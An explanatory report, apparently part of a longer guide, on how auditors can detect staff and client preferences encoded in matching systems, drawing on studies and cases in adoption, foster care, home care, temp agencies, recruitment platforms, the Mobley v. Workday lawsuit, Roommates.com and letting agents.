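The evidence of staff preferences in Pennsylvania comes from a survey, not from the scoring tool. In spring 2011, the researchers and an exchange manager surveyed the caseworkers of all active children. Of the respondents, 65% agreed that they knew of caseworkers "whose personal preferences lead to negative perceptions towards some families", and 23% disagreed. When asked about caseworkers who struggled to make placement decisions because they were emotionally attached to the children, 53% said they knew of some and 37% disagreed.

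Respondents were describing colleagues, and many of them may have had the same few people in mind, so these figures don't mean that 65% of caseworkers were biased. The question also didn't mention race, gender or sexuality, so the personal preferences could have been about religion, income or untidy houses. The survey is still good evidence that caseworkers saw the problem as common.

Under the original rule, a caseworker's dislike of a family would affect which of the five to ten recommended families the caseworker contacted and put before the committee, but not the family's score. An auditor would therefore need to compare the families on the exchange's lists with those the caseworker pursued, which is impossible if the agency keeps a record of only the final placement.

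The exchange was also preparing new questions about families, so that it could compare the answers with what the child or the caseworker wanted, such as a family without certain pets or without other children of certain ages. A caseworker may have good reasons for such requirements, such as a child's fear of dogs. But a field for what the caseworker wants lets staff preferences directly affect the score, so the agency should restrict what people can enter there and ask for a reason.

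### Family-Match

Family-Match is an adoption-matching tool from Adoption-Share, a non-profit organisation in Georgia. Thea Ramirez, a former social worker, developed it with Gian Gonzaga and Heather Setrakian, who had worked at the dating site eharmony. Through interviews and public records requests, the Associated Press found that the tool's proprietary algorithm had scored children and families on more than 250 sensitive data points, including whether a young person had been sexually abused or had a criminal record. Many agency officials said they hadn't known this.

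The tool has also changed. In slides about its work in Florida, Adoption-Share (2022) said that parents' experience and expectations contributed significantly to failed placements, and it planned to add both to the algorithm's second version. Auditors would therefore learn little about the second version from an audit of the first.

Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?* that Virginia and Georgia dropped Family-Match after trials that produced only one or two adoptions a year. Tennessee ended its pilot before rollout because of technical problems. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said the tool wasn't useful and often led them to families unwilling to take the child. In the reporters' main article, *One of the few adoption algorithms* (2023), Connie Going, a longtime Florida social worker, said Family-Match gave waiting parents false hope.

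Florida agencies were more positive about Family-Match, saying it helped them reach a wider pool of parents. Ramirez declined an interview but wrote in an email that Family-Match was "a valuable tool" for those who actively used it. Georgia signed a new agreement in July 2023 to use the tool for free. According to FBC News's version of the story, Virginia had also resumed business with Ramirez.

Family-Match has continued to spread since then. St. Johns County's *Family-Match Software Licensing Agreement* (2025) went before the Florida county's commissioners in January 2025. *State Now Using 'Family-Match' to Help with Adoptions* (Velasquez, 2025) announced the software's introduction in Nevada that November. On its website, Adoption-Share advertises a 60% improvement in placement stability over the national average, based on an analysis by Setrakian and Gonzaga, who built the model. It also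 reports an increase of nearly 25% in finalised adoptions among the hardest-to-place children, citing a 2025 study by Slaugh and others.

This evidence covers whether Family-Match leads to adoptions, not whether it treats parents differently by race or sexual orientation. The published accounts of the investigation include neither the weights nor the effect of a parent's race, sexual orientation or household composition on the score. The poor results in Virginia and Georgia aren't evidence of discrimination. A rise in adoptions wouldn't be evidence against it either, because a tool could place more children while still ranking some suitable couples too low.

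An agency considering Family-Match should ask for the full list of inputs, an explanation of what the score is meant to predict, and a test account in which it can change one answer at a time and see what happens to the score. It should ask the same of competitors such as ECAP, which compares children's needs with the characteristics of foster families. The University of Kansas' *KU-backed software expanding to match children, adoptive families* reports that ECAP won a contract in Maine. The agency should also keep its own record of which recommended families its caseworkers turned down and why, since a vendor may not collect the reasons.

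### Do agencies prefer heterosexual carers?

The best evidence on how foster agencies treat same-sex couples comes from an experiment with invented applicants. Mackenzie-Liu, Schwegman and Lopoo (2020), in *Do Foster Care Agencies Discriminate Against Gay Couples?*, emailed foster agencies across the United States in the summer of 2019. Each agency received two enquiries about a month apart, one from a heterosexual married couple and one from a same-sex married couple. The sender indicated the couple's orientation by mentioning a husband or wife. All the names suggested white couples, and the researchers randomly varied which of two equivalent scripts came first.

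Within the same agency, gay male couples were 3.7 percentage points less likely than heterosexual couples to get a reply, but this difference was not statistically significant. The length and speed of replies differed much more. Gay male couples received 52% fewer words, counting no reply as zero words, and waited about two hours longer than heterosexual couples, who usually waited two and three-quarter hours.

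Among agencies that answered both emails, 29% told the heterosexual couple about an information session, which is typically the next step towards becoming a foster parent. The share was 17 percentage points lower for gay male couples. These couples were also 73% less likely to receive an application form, and the replies they received contained fewer greetings and less positive language. The differences in practical information remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

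Lesbian couples, however, fared no worse than heterosexual couples on any of these measures, so a simple preference for heterosexual carers would not explain this pattern. Mackenzie-Liu and colleagues suggest that agencies may prefer female carers, which would fit it, since only the gay male couples included no woman. Prejudice specifically against gay men would also fit. An experiment with single men and single women could help separate these explanations by showing whether agencies also give worse replies to men who don't mention a husband.

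Auditors should therefore analyze gay male and lesbian couples separately. In the same experiment, agencies answered 49.9% of gay male couples and 59.3% of lesbian couples. An audit with a single "same-sex" category would have missed this difference, because the combined reply rate was about 55%, almost exactly the rate for heterosexual couples.

The experiment also suggests that some people are missing from the records. These emails came before training, licensing or any match with a child. A couple who never hear about the information session may give up, and then they won't appear in the database that a matching system learns from. The agency could audit all its placement decisions and still find that staff treated every licensed couple fairly. To find the problem, it would have to keep enquiries and replies and compare how long people waited and what the agency sent them, because counting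 replies alone would miss most of the difference in treatment.

#### Faith-based agencies

Some US states allow religious agencies to turn away same-sex couples, so the poor replies might have come mainly from those agencies. In *Do Faith-Based Foster Care Agencies Respond Equally to All Clients?*, Mackenzie-Liu, Schwegman and Lopoo (2022) used the same emails and looked up the religious affiliation of all 1,147 agencies, classifying 135 as religious.

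Religious agencies answered 37.3% of gay male couples, while other agencies answered 51.4%. Both answered about 55% of heterosexual couples. After adjusting for region, the researchers estimated that the gap in reply rates between heterosexual and gay male couples was 14.3 percentage points wider at religious agencies than at other agencies.

The evidence for this large gap is weak. Each agency received emails only from husbands or only from wives, so only some of the 135 religious agencies heard from a gay male couple. The p-value was 0.036 before correction for multiple tests and 0.10 afterwards. When the researchers compared religious agencies only with other private ones, the estimate fell to 9.6 points and was no longer significant. They calculated that a reliable answer would need a sample at least twice as large. Secular private agencies and public agencies also sent gay male couples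 shorter replies.

#### What social workers' choices reveal

*Not Without My Sister* (Inman, 2025) estimates the "revealed preferences" of US social workers, meaning the priorities that their placement decisions imply. The paper is also about same-sex couples, but it does not estimate whether social workers prefer heterosexual carers, so it is not evidence that they do.

Inman used federal records of children in foster care to study the effects of legalising same-sex marriage. The main analysis covers 25 states where legalisation also gave same-sex couples the right to adopt jointly. Legalisation made children in their first year of care about 4 percentage points more likely to be placed with a family instead of in a group home or institution. Older children, disabled children, boys and non-white children tended to benefit most. Inman thinks the most likely reason is that more same-sex couples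 came forward to foster.

The revealed preferences are about keeping siblings together. When a social worker can't find one home for two siblings, they may have to split them up or put both in a group home. Inman uses a model to estimate from these decisions how much social workers value keeping the siblings together. On average, the value was clearly positive for two children under ten and slightly negative for a younger child with an older one. The model doesn't have to specify what kinds of families were available, and the federal data contain little about foster parents, so the model can't show whether a social worker would pick a heterosexual couple over an equally suitable same-sex couple.

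Inman assumes that social workers act in the children's best interests, and says that the welfare estimates would have to be interpreted differently if the social workers had other preferences. A matching system trained on social workers' choices relies on the same assumption, though usually nobody states it.

No published audit appears to show that a care-matching system in use has learned to prefer heterosexual carers. The concern is a reasonable inference from how agencies treat people and how models learn from choices, but the experiment with foster agencies suggests that a system would be more likely to learn to disfavour gay men than same-sex couples in general. The lack of an audit isn't very reassuring, because such an audit is hard to run. Mackenzie-Liu and colleagues note that most administrative data don't record sexual orientation, so an auditor would have to infer it from household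 details or use invented profiles.

### Gender and race in home-care hiring

In home care, too, the evidence only partly supports what people expect. Around 80% of US home health and personal care aides are women, which suggests that employers prefer women for the work. In *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* (2020), a field experiment on hiring in five European labour markets, employers preferred white women to white men for jobs that people associate with women, but women of colour had no such advantage over men of the same race. The experiment wasn't specifically about home care, but it tested real employers across a range of jobs.

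An audit that checks gender and race separately can miss a low selection rate for women of colour. Suppose that in each of the invented agency's no-request cases, two of the four women were white and two were women of colour, and that white women received 1,020 of the placements and women of colour 360. The selection rates would be 34% for white women, 12% for women of colour and 8% for men. The overall rate of 23% for women would be accurate, but it would hide that women of colour were selected almost as rarely as men. An auditor should calculate the rate for each combination of race and gender, as long as there are enough cases in each.

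Nguyen (2024), in *Gender-based Discrimination in Care Services*, studied home care directly and got results that stereotypes would not predict. In July 2023, 1,581 people took part online. Half imagined hiring a personal care assistant for their elderly parents, and the other half imagined hiring a fitness instructor for a retirement home. Each participant saw four worker profiles with randomly assigned qualifications and experience. Each profile had a portrait of a man who was Asian, Black or white and looked either masculine or feminine.

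In Nguyen's study of people hiring a care assistant, masculine Asian men and feminine Black men had interview rates 15 to 20 percentage points higher than feminine white men, whose rate was 40%. An extra year of experience raised the rate by about as much. Nguyen had expected people to favour feminine men over masculine men of the same race, and to rank Asian workers first and Black workers last.

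This doesn't prove that Asian and Black carers have an advantage. The participants leaned liberal, and when Nguyen asked what the study was about, half mentioned gender, race or appearance, so some may have given the answers they thought were acceptable. Only 17.5% recognised the masculine Black worker as Black, although the analysis used the race that participants perceived. Nguyen also suggests that the mostly white participants may have thought of Asian and Black workers as "a good fit" for low-paid work. The high selection rate could then come from a stereotype that hurts the same workers when they apply for better jobs.

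The experiment had no female workers, so it can't show whether people prefer women as carers. Its participants were in the position of a client's family, not a coordinator, and faced no consequences if they chose badly. But they had to guess how their parents would rate each worker, which is close to what a coordinator does when a family leaves the preference field blank. An agency could ask its coordinators to guess how clients would rate its own worker profiles, then compare those guesses with what clients say when asked.

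## Finding staff preferences in recruitment records

Temp agencies send workers to client companies, often for only a few days or weeks. They keep much the same records as care agencies, including clients' requests, notes about workers and lists of past placements. Staff at some temp agencies have also used codes for workers' race or sex.

### Codes for race and sex

Between 1997 and 2001, a Paris branch of the staffing company Adecco gave more than 500 workers of colour the code "PR4". A court convicted Adecco for this practice in 2024.

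Two American examples rest on allegations rather than court findings. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, sued Area Temps, an Ohio agency. According to ABA Journal's *Temp Agency Pays $650K to Settle EEOC Suit*, the EEOC accused the agency of using "chocolate cupcake" for young African-American women, "hockey player" for young white men and "small hands" for women. Area Temps paid $650,000 to settle, so no court ruled on the accusation. In Chicago, dispatchers, the employees who assign workers to jobs, reported that "guapos" and "feos" (Spanish for "handsome" and "ugly") were codes for workers' ethnicity.

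Nobody has reported that an agency trained a model on these codes, so we can only infer what a model would do with them. Suppose a temp agency trains one on its past placements, with the code as a column. When clients needed receptionists, dispatchers picked 2% of the available workers who had the code and 10% of the equally qualified workers who didn't. If the same mix of workers was available for every request, a conditional logit model would give the code a weight of about −1.6, the natural logarithm of 0.2. The model wouldn't need a separate column for race to do this, and an auditor who looked only for columns with names like "ethnicity" would miss the code.

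The code could also raise some scores. Suppose that for kitchen jobs, dispatchers picked 18% of the workers with the code and 10% of the others, and that kitchen and reception jobs were equally common. Workers with the code would have an overall selection rate of 10%, the same as everyone else. The selection-rate ratio would be 1, even though the agency was steering them into kitchens and away from reception desks. Auditors should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each type of job.

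Phrases in notes are harder to spot than codes in a column. "Hockey player" looks like a hobby, and "small hands" could mean that someone is suited to fiddly assembly work. A filter for words about race and sex would miss both, but a model trained on the notes could still use them to predict who was sent where.

An auditor could list the codes and short phrases that recur in the files and check which ones are much more common for one race or sex. This will also turn up innocent entries, such as forklift licences, so the auditor would then need to ask staff what each entry means. They may be the only people who know. An auditor couldn't use a dictionary to find out which group the Chicago dispatchers meant by "guapos". If staff say an entry records a qualification, the auditor can check that. For example, if "small hands" were a note about dexterity, it should also appear in some men's files.

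Even a code with an obvious meaning doesn't show whether the preference was the client's or the dispatcher's. The client's written requests may not settle this, because a client who knows a request is unlawful has good reason to make it by phone.

The agency should save a copy of the codes before removing them from the training data, because they are unusually direct evidence of how staff classified people. As with the gender column, deleting the codes may not be enough.

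### What recruiters' clicks can show

Most recruiters never write down their preferences, even in coded language. But recruitment websites can record which profiles appeared on a recruiter's screen, which ones they opened and whom they contacted. An auditor can use these logs to see whom the recruiter passed over, which a list of placements doesn't show.

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, used logs from Job-Room, the recruitment platform of the Swiss public employment service. Recruiters on Job-Room enter the requirements for a job and get a list of suitable candidates. They can then open a profile and click a button to see the candidate's contact details. The Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the study, reports in its press release *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites* that the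 data covered more than 450,000 searches between March and December 2017. Recruiters opened 3.4 million of the 16.9 million profiles in the results.

In ordinary hiring records, a gap between two groups could be due to something the employer noticed at an interview but didn't record. On Job-Room, recruiters decided whom to contact from what was on the screen. The researchers had the same information and used machine learning to adjust for every relevant characteristic in it, then compared the contact rates of candidates who were otherwise alike.

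Recruiters contacted people from immigrant and minority ethnic groups 4–19% less often than citizens from the majority group, depending on their country of origin. There was no gender gap on average, but women were 7% less likely to hear from recruiters in male-dominated occupations, and men were 13% less likely to in female-dominated ones. The finding for men is some of the best evidence that recruiters hold a preference like the one at the invented care agency, although it covers female-dominated occupations in general rather than care work specifically.

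The penalty for foreign origin was larger around noon and late in the day, when recruiters spent less time on each CV. This fits Agan and colleagues' findings on rushed choices of films. But Hangartner and colleagues found no evidence that recruiters spent less time on minority candidates' profiles than on others', so an agency that logged only how long recruiters viewed each profile would have missed the discrimination.

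The Swiss data are nine years old and underrepresent management jobs. A click on the contact button is also only an early step toward a job offer. Comparing the people on a recruiter's screen can't reveal a preference that operates through the search itself. If a recruiter filters out everyone with a gap in employment, the comparison leaves those people out, and many of them may be women.

### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

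A newer study compares the people recruiters contact with everyone in the database. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search more than 180,000 CVs for candidates for clients' vacancies. In 2023 it introduced a matching system that uses the job advert and the CVs to recommend 100 candidates for each job. Recruiters can go through this list before starting their own search, or skip it.

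For *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Toine Bogers examined 58,765 jobs from the 27 months between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters looked at the system's ranked list of candidates for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, counting everyone whose CV was online. To see what would have happened without recruiters, they took the system's highest-ranked candidates for each job, as many as the recruiter had contacted.

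The average ratio was 0.70 for the system's top candidates, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at it first. The logs also allowed a breakdown by stage. In the table, "viewed" means the recruiter saw a candidate's summary in a list of results, and "clicked" means the recruiter opened the CV.

| Women's rate divided by men's | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
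| Recruiter skipped the list | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Recruiter looked at the list: candidates from the list | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Recruiter looked at the list: candidates from the search afterwards | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

In the first row, women were already underrepresented among the people recruiters viewed, with a ratio of 0.69. The ratio rose to 0.81 among the people they contacted, because recruiters contacted the women they had viewed at a rate about 18% higher than the men (0.813 divided by 0.687). The shortfall therefore arose before the viewing stage, from the search terms and filters, the search engine's ranking, or which vacancies Jobindex had to fill. An auditor with only the final contacts would see the 0.81 and might instead conclude that recruiters were passing over women.

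Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement at later stages to deliberation, since recruiters look most carefully at the people they contact. They also suggest that recruiters may be aiming for a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not. Another possibility is that the search was worse at finding suitable women than suitable men, so the women it found were better matches on average. This would be the same selection effect that Rambachan and Roth describe for hiring. Researchers can't use the logs to distinguish between these explanations without a measure of how well each candidate suited the job.

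#### Does looking at the list first help?

The study's main conclusion is that recruiters and the system produced fairer results together than either did alone. The evidence that looking at the list caused the improvement is fairly weak, because recruiters chose when to look at it, often based on how hard the job seemed or which industry it was in. The system's own top candidates had a slightly higher ratio in the jobs where recruiters looked at the list (0.71) than in all jobs (0.70), so recruiters might have contacted more women for those jobs even without looking at the list.

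The difference is also smaller than the 0.063 given in the paper's text, a figure that also appears there for another comparison. The averages, 0.854 and 0.813, are 0.041 apart. An agency could test whether a list of recommendations helps by showing it for a random half of its jobs.

Recruiters elsewhere may not correct a system's recommendations at all. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues, who found that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed people's decisions.

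#### Why the system recommended fewer women

Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 and removed names and photos from the search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned its bias from recruiters' choices before that date. Jobindex did not retrain the system during the study, so any such bias would have remained for all 27 months.

This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and the training data makes it less obvious. The system learned from candidates' positive or negative replies to recruiters' messages about jobs, not from recruiters' decisions about whom to contact. Recruiters' preferences could influence these labels only indirectly, by determining who received a message and for which job. If recruiters had held women to a higher standard, the women they contacted might have been more likely to reply positively, which could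 have reversed the bias.

Another possible cause is that women were less interested in the jobs that recruiters offered them, perhaps because the offers were worse matches. Jobindex could compare how men and women replied to offers of the same job. It could also train a second version only on replies to messages sent after the names and photos disappeared. If old recruiter bias is the cause, the second version should recommend more women.

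#### What the ratio leaves out

The monthly ratios compare all women with all men in the database, whatever their qualifications. This alone can push a ratio below 1. Suppose a database contains 1,000 men, of whom 800 are technicians and 200 are nurses, and 1,000 women, of whom 200 are technicians and 800 are nurses. Recruiters need to contact 600 technicians and 400 nurses, and they ignore gender. They will contact 560 men and 440 women, for a ratio of 0.79, only because there is more demand for technicians.

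Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratio within each of 87 job categories. If the mix of vacancies explained everything, these ratios should be close to 1. In fact, recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of the categories. The ratios varied widely, as some of the most male- and female-dominated categories show:

| Job category | CVs in the category | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
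|---|---|---|
| Hairdressing and personal care | 63.1% women | 3.19 |
| Medical secretary | 88.3% women | 2.43 |
| Nurse and midwife | 70.5% women | 0.87 |
| Childcare | 63.7% women | 0.73 |
| Executive management and board of directors | 75.3% men | 1.39 |
| Electrician | 81.3% men | 0.59 |
| Telecommunications and data communication | 76.2% men | 0.37 |

Childcare is the closest of these to matching carers with families, and recruiters there contacted men at a higher rate than women. Men also had the higher rate in five of the ten most female-dominated categories, whereas in the Swiss study they were at a disadvantage in such occupations. Kaya and Bogers suggest that Danish recruiters may be overcompensating for the shortage of men in these fields. But recruiters couldn't see candidates' names or gender in the search results, so they would have had to infer gender from something else.

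The difference may also come from the calculation. The Danish study used an automatic classifier to sort CVs into broad categories, and its ratios don't adjust for experience or skills within a category. The Swiss researchers adjusted for everything relevant on the screen, so their figures are a better estimate of what recruiters preferred. The Danish study is more useful for showing at which stage women dropped out.

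Differences between individual recruiters at Jobindex accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender fairness between jobs, so retraining a few people would have achieved little. The researchers think recruiters may have differed so little because they all used the same search engine. Jobs for which recruiters contacted a higher ratio of women to men did not get fewer positive replies. The correlation was slightly positive (0.067), which suggests that Jobindex could contact more women without annoying more candidates.

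### What Mobley v. Workday has and hasn't settled

The most closely watched US lawsuit over AI hiring software is against Workday, whose platform employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and every one rejected him.

Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign that software did the screening with little human review, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They also argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

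#### Which tool might learn an employer's preferences

An allegation in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) describes how a staff preference could become a rule. It appears in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that allowed part of the case to move forward. According to the complaint, a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can observe that an employer "disfavors certain candidates who are members of a protected class" and then recommend such candidates less often. The complaint also alleges that the algorithms train only on a company's current employees. If so, the training data would not include the people whom past recruiters turned away.

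Workday told the court that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but it offered no evidence for this at the time. The order also discusses Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. As Workday describes it, this tool compares two texts and doesn't learn from recruiters' choices. Its ratings could still disadvantage a group, for example if older applicants used different words for the same skills, but staff preferences wouldn't be the cause. A company that buys a platform like this should ask about each feature separately, starting with what the vendor trained it to predict.

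The Connector may no longer be central to the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of two court filings, lists three challenged features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight (which measures how well an application fits a job) and Fetch (which finds past applicants for new jobs). Workday says two companies built them and trained them on different data. The plaintiffs still allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday still denies.

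#### What the court has decided

So far the court has ruled on which claims can go ahead and who can join them, but not on whether the software discriminates. In July 2024 it dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged specific facts to support them, but it let the disparate impact claims proceed, which don't require proof of intent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that Mobley may ask to restore the dismissed claims if evidence of intent emerges.

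The court also accepted that Workday could plausibly count as an "agent" of its customers, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports. The court reasoned that employers may have handed their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to the software. Vendors of matching systems could therefore be directly liable for what their software does on a client's behalf.

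In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. At that stage the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations that they were in a similar situation. The order let them notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 have joined.

On March 6, 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not just employees, bring disparate impact claims. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could discriminate through proxies.

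On June 22 Judge Lin allowed a claim about such proxies to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that one plaintiff alleges the tools may infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The judge also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly develops and runs the tools there. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it, so the dismissal is not evidence of how the software treats Asian applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

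#### What remains untested

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the existing age group. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined that group, and that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject.

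Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about whether the software made a difference, because people tend to join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so their statements would describe mostly rejections either way. A proper test would compare the selection rates of all applicants, including successful ones, with and without each feature.

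The plaintiffs don't have the data for such a test of the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Workday's filings, the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The summary also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday tells the press that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026, that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

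In the same order, the judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand that data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs, when asked for the data, to get it from Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce documents on the demographics of its own workforce, since it uses the same AI tools for its own hiring.

The next hearing, on March 9, 2027, will deal with whether the applicants can sue as a group. A company that uses hiring software shouldn't wait for the case to learn how well such tools work. It already has its applicants' records, and can save every score with the recruiter's decision and the version of the software that produced the score. Before signing a contract, it can also ask for the vendor's bias tests in writing because, judging by the Workday order, a vendor may be able to keep them confidential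 once a dispute begins.

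## Finding encoded preferences in housing and roommate matching

A housing match can involve a tenant, a landlord, a letting agent and a scoring form, and an auditor has to work out where a preference came from. The best-documented cases differ on this, and few involve software that learns:

| Case | Source of the preference | Does software learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roommates.com, a US site for finding roommates | Users, answering compulsory questions | No, the site applied fixed filters |
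| Letting agents in Belgium and the Netherlands | Landlords, with additions by agents | No |
| Airbnb | Hosts, who act as landlords | Yes, the search ranking learns from hosts' rejections |
| Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles | The scoring form, and the staff who use it | No, researchers have only proposed it |

### Roommates.com

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Before users could search or post a listing, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. They also had to state their roommate preferences on the same three points.

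*Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the site's menus. People looking for a room had to choose between living with straight or gay men, only straight men, only gay men, or no men. For children, the options were "I will live with children" and "I will not live with children". The site used the answers to filter search results and email alerts. For example, a man who registered as gay got no email about a room whose owner accepted only straight men, straight women and lesbians. At the end of registration, users could write anything in a blank box called "Additional Comments".

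Two fair-housing groups sued the site under California law and the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in selling and renting homes. The site claimed immunity under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Eight of the eleven judges mostly disagreed. A site loses this immunity if it helps develop the unlawful content, which they took to mean contributing materially to what makes it unlawful. Roommates.com had written the questions and the possible answers, and required users to answer them to use the site. It therefore had no immunity for the questionnaire, the profile pages that displayed the answers, or the search and email filters. It kept its immunity for the comments box, where some users had demanded a roommate of a particular race, because it hadn't told anyone what to write there.

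The majority said that a housing site could let users filter emails by their own criteria, as long as it didn't require them to use discriminatory ones. The three dissenting judges thought this left websites with no clear rule. They argued that sorting information and offering drop-down menus are ordinary website functions, and that the majority had confused immunity with the question of whether the site had broken housing law.

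The 2008 ruling left that second question open. A lower court then ruled that the site had broken the law, ordered it to stop, and awarded the fair-housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reversed this decision and ordered judgment for the site.

The Fair Housing Act applies to the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which the court acknowledged could include a room in a shared home. But roommates share kitchens and bathrooms and are present while each other sleeps, so restricting whom they may live with would raise serious constitutional doubts about privacy and freedom of association. Because courts prefer a reasonable reading of a law that avoids such doubts, the court read "dwelling" as an independent living unit. The judges mentioned women who want a female roommate for safety and an Orthodox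 Jew who wants to keep a kosher kitchen. They read California's law the same way, though one judge dissented on that point. Since users could lawfully choose roommates by sex, sexual orientation or family status, the site could lawfully help them do it.

A company that rents out whole apartments can't rely on this ruling. The court said it was "quite clear" that the site's conduct would have violated the Act if the Act applied to shared homes.

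The questionnaire was also a poor way to find out what people wanted, whatever its legal status. A mandatory question records preferences that some users would never have volunteered. Someone who slightly preferred a home without children, but would happily live with the right family, had to choose between "will" and "will not". Suppose 150 of 1,000 room seekers would rule out children unprompted, but 450 do so when the form makes them choose. A family with a spare room then loses 450 possible tenants instead of 150.

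Roommates.com used the answers only to filter results, but the same answers would distort the data for a system that learned from users' messages. The 300 extra people would never message a family with children, because the site never showed them one. A model trained on the messages could treat the lack of messages as evidence that these people dislike children.

A site can measure how much its form contributes to the preferences users state by making the question optional for a random half of new users and comparing the two groups' answers. Comments are a rougher check, since users may mention sex, sexuality or children only because they have just answered three questions about them.

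### What letting agents do when a landlord asks

Letting agents hear requests that landlords would not put in an advert. In Verstraete and Verhaeghe's *Ethnic discrimination upon request?*, callers phoned 400 agents in Brussels, posing as owners moving abroad for work. After routine questions about fees, the caller asked the agent not to let the property to "foreigners", saying that friends had had bad experiences. If the agent offered to draw up a list of candidates, the caller asked for only natives to be on it.

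| Agent's response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Agreed to turn foreigners away, discourage them or list only natives | 32% |
| Refused a natives-only list, but offered a list from which the owner could choose | 28% |
| Proposed strict selection on other criteria, such as income or language | 22% |
| Refused | 14% |
| Wouldn't discuss it by phone, or had to ask the boss | 5% |

When other researchers used the same scenario in Belgium in 2013–14, 42% of agents agreed and 14% refused. Agents in the later study were less likely to agree openly but no more likely to refuse. The main increase was in strict selection on other criteria, from 5% to 22%. One such criterion, a language requirement, could exclude many of the same people.

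Few Dutch agents refused either. In the *Monitor discriminatie bij woningverhuur*, a national study of rental discrimination, only 15 of 105 agents clearly did so. *Onderzoek discriminatie bij woningverhuur 2023*, a later round, reports that the share willing to exclude Moroccans, Turks and Poles on request fell from 80% to 73%.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as complying. DutchNews' *More evidence that some Amsterdam rental agents will discriminate* (2021) reports that 13 agents in an Amsterdam test refused and 29 were prepared to help in some way. Of those 29, 13 would list only people with Dutch names, 11 would leave the choice to the landlord, and five suggested other criteria, such as language skills. So 31% of all the agents tested would exclude people themselves, almost the same share as in Brussels. Including those who would leave the choice to the landlord raises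 the share to 57% in Amsterdam and 60% in Brussels.

All of this evidence comes from what agents told a possible client on the phone. Some may have promised more than they would do, and others may have been more careful than they are in practice.

#### What such a request leaves in the files

The callers wrote down what agents said, and had no access to the agents' records. But many agents in Brussels explained how they would carry out the request, which gives an auditor some idea of what to look for.

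One agent would tell callers with an accent that somebody had already taken an option on the apartment. An auditor could compare the date of the call with the date a tenant committed. Another agent would tell unwanted candidates that their income was too low, so a file might list "insufficient income" as the reason for rejecting someone whose payslips show they earned enough. Some agents would ask certain candidates for extra documents, which could leave a group with unusually many incomplete applications.

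Other agents would attach a copy of each candidate's identity card and let the owner draw conclusions. The file would then contain only a list of candidates and the owner's choice, with no instruction to discriminate and no decision by the agent.

Several agents said they would let everyone view the property and make the selection afterwards. A check of viewing invitations would miss any discrimination in that selection. The *Monitor* found that gay couples were as likely as heterosexual couples to be invited to a viewing, but that result covers only the agent's or landlord's first response, not who got the home.

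Some agents added to the owner's request. The callers had said only "foreigners", but agents distinguished desirable expats, such as European Commission staff, from immigrants on welfare. One said the agency discouraged people from Burundi. An auditor who knew about the owner's request might attribute the whole pattern, including these staff preferences, to the owner.

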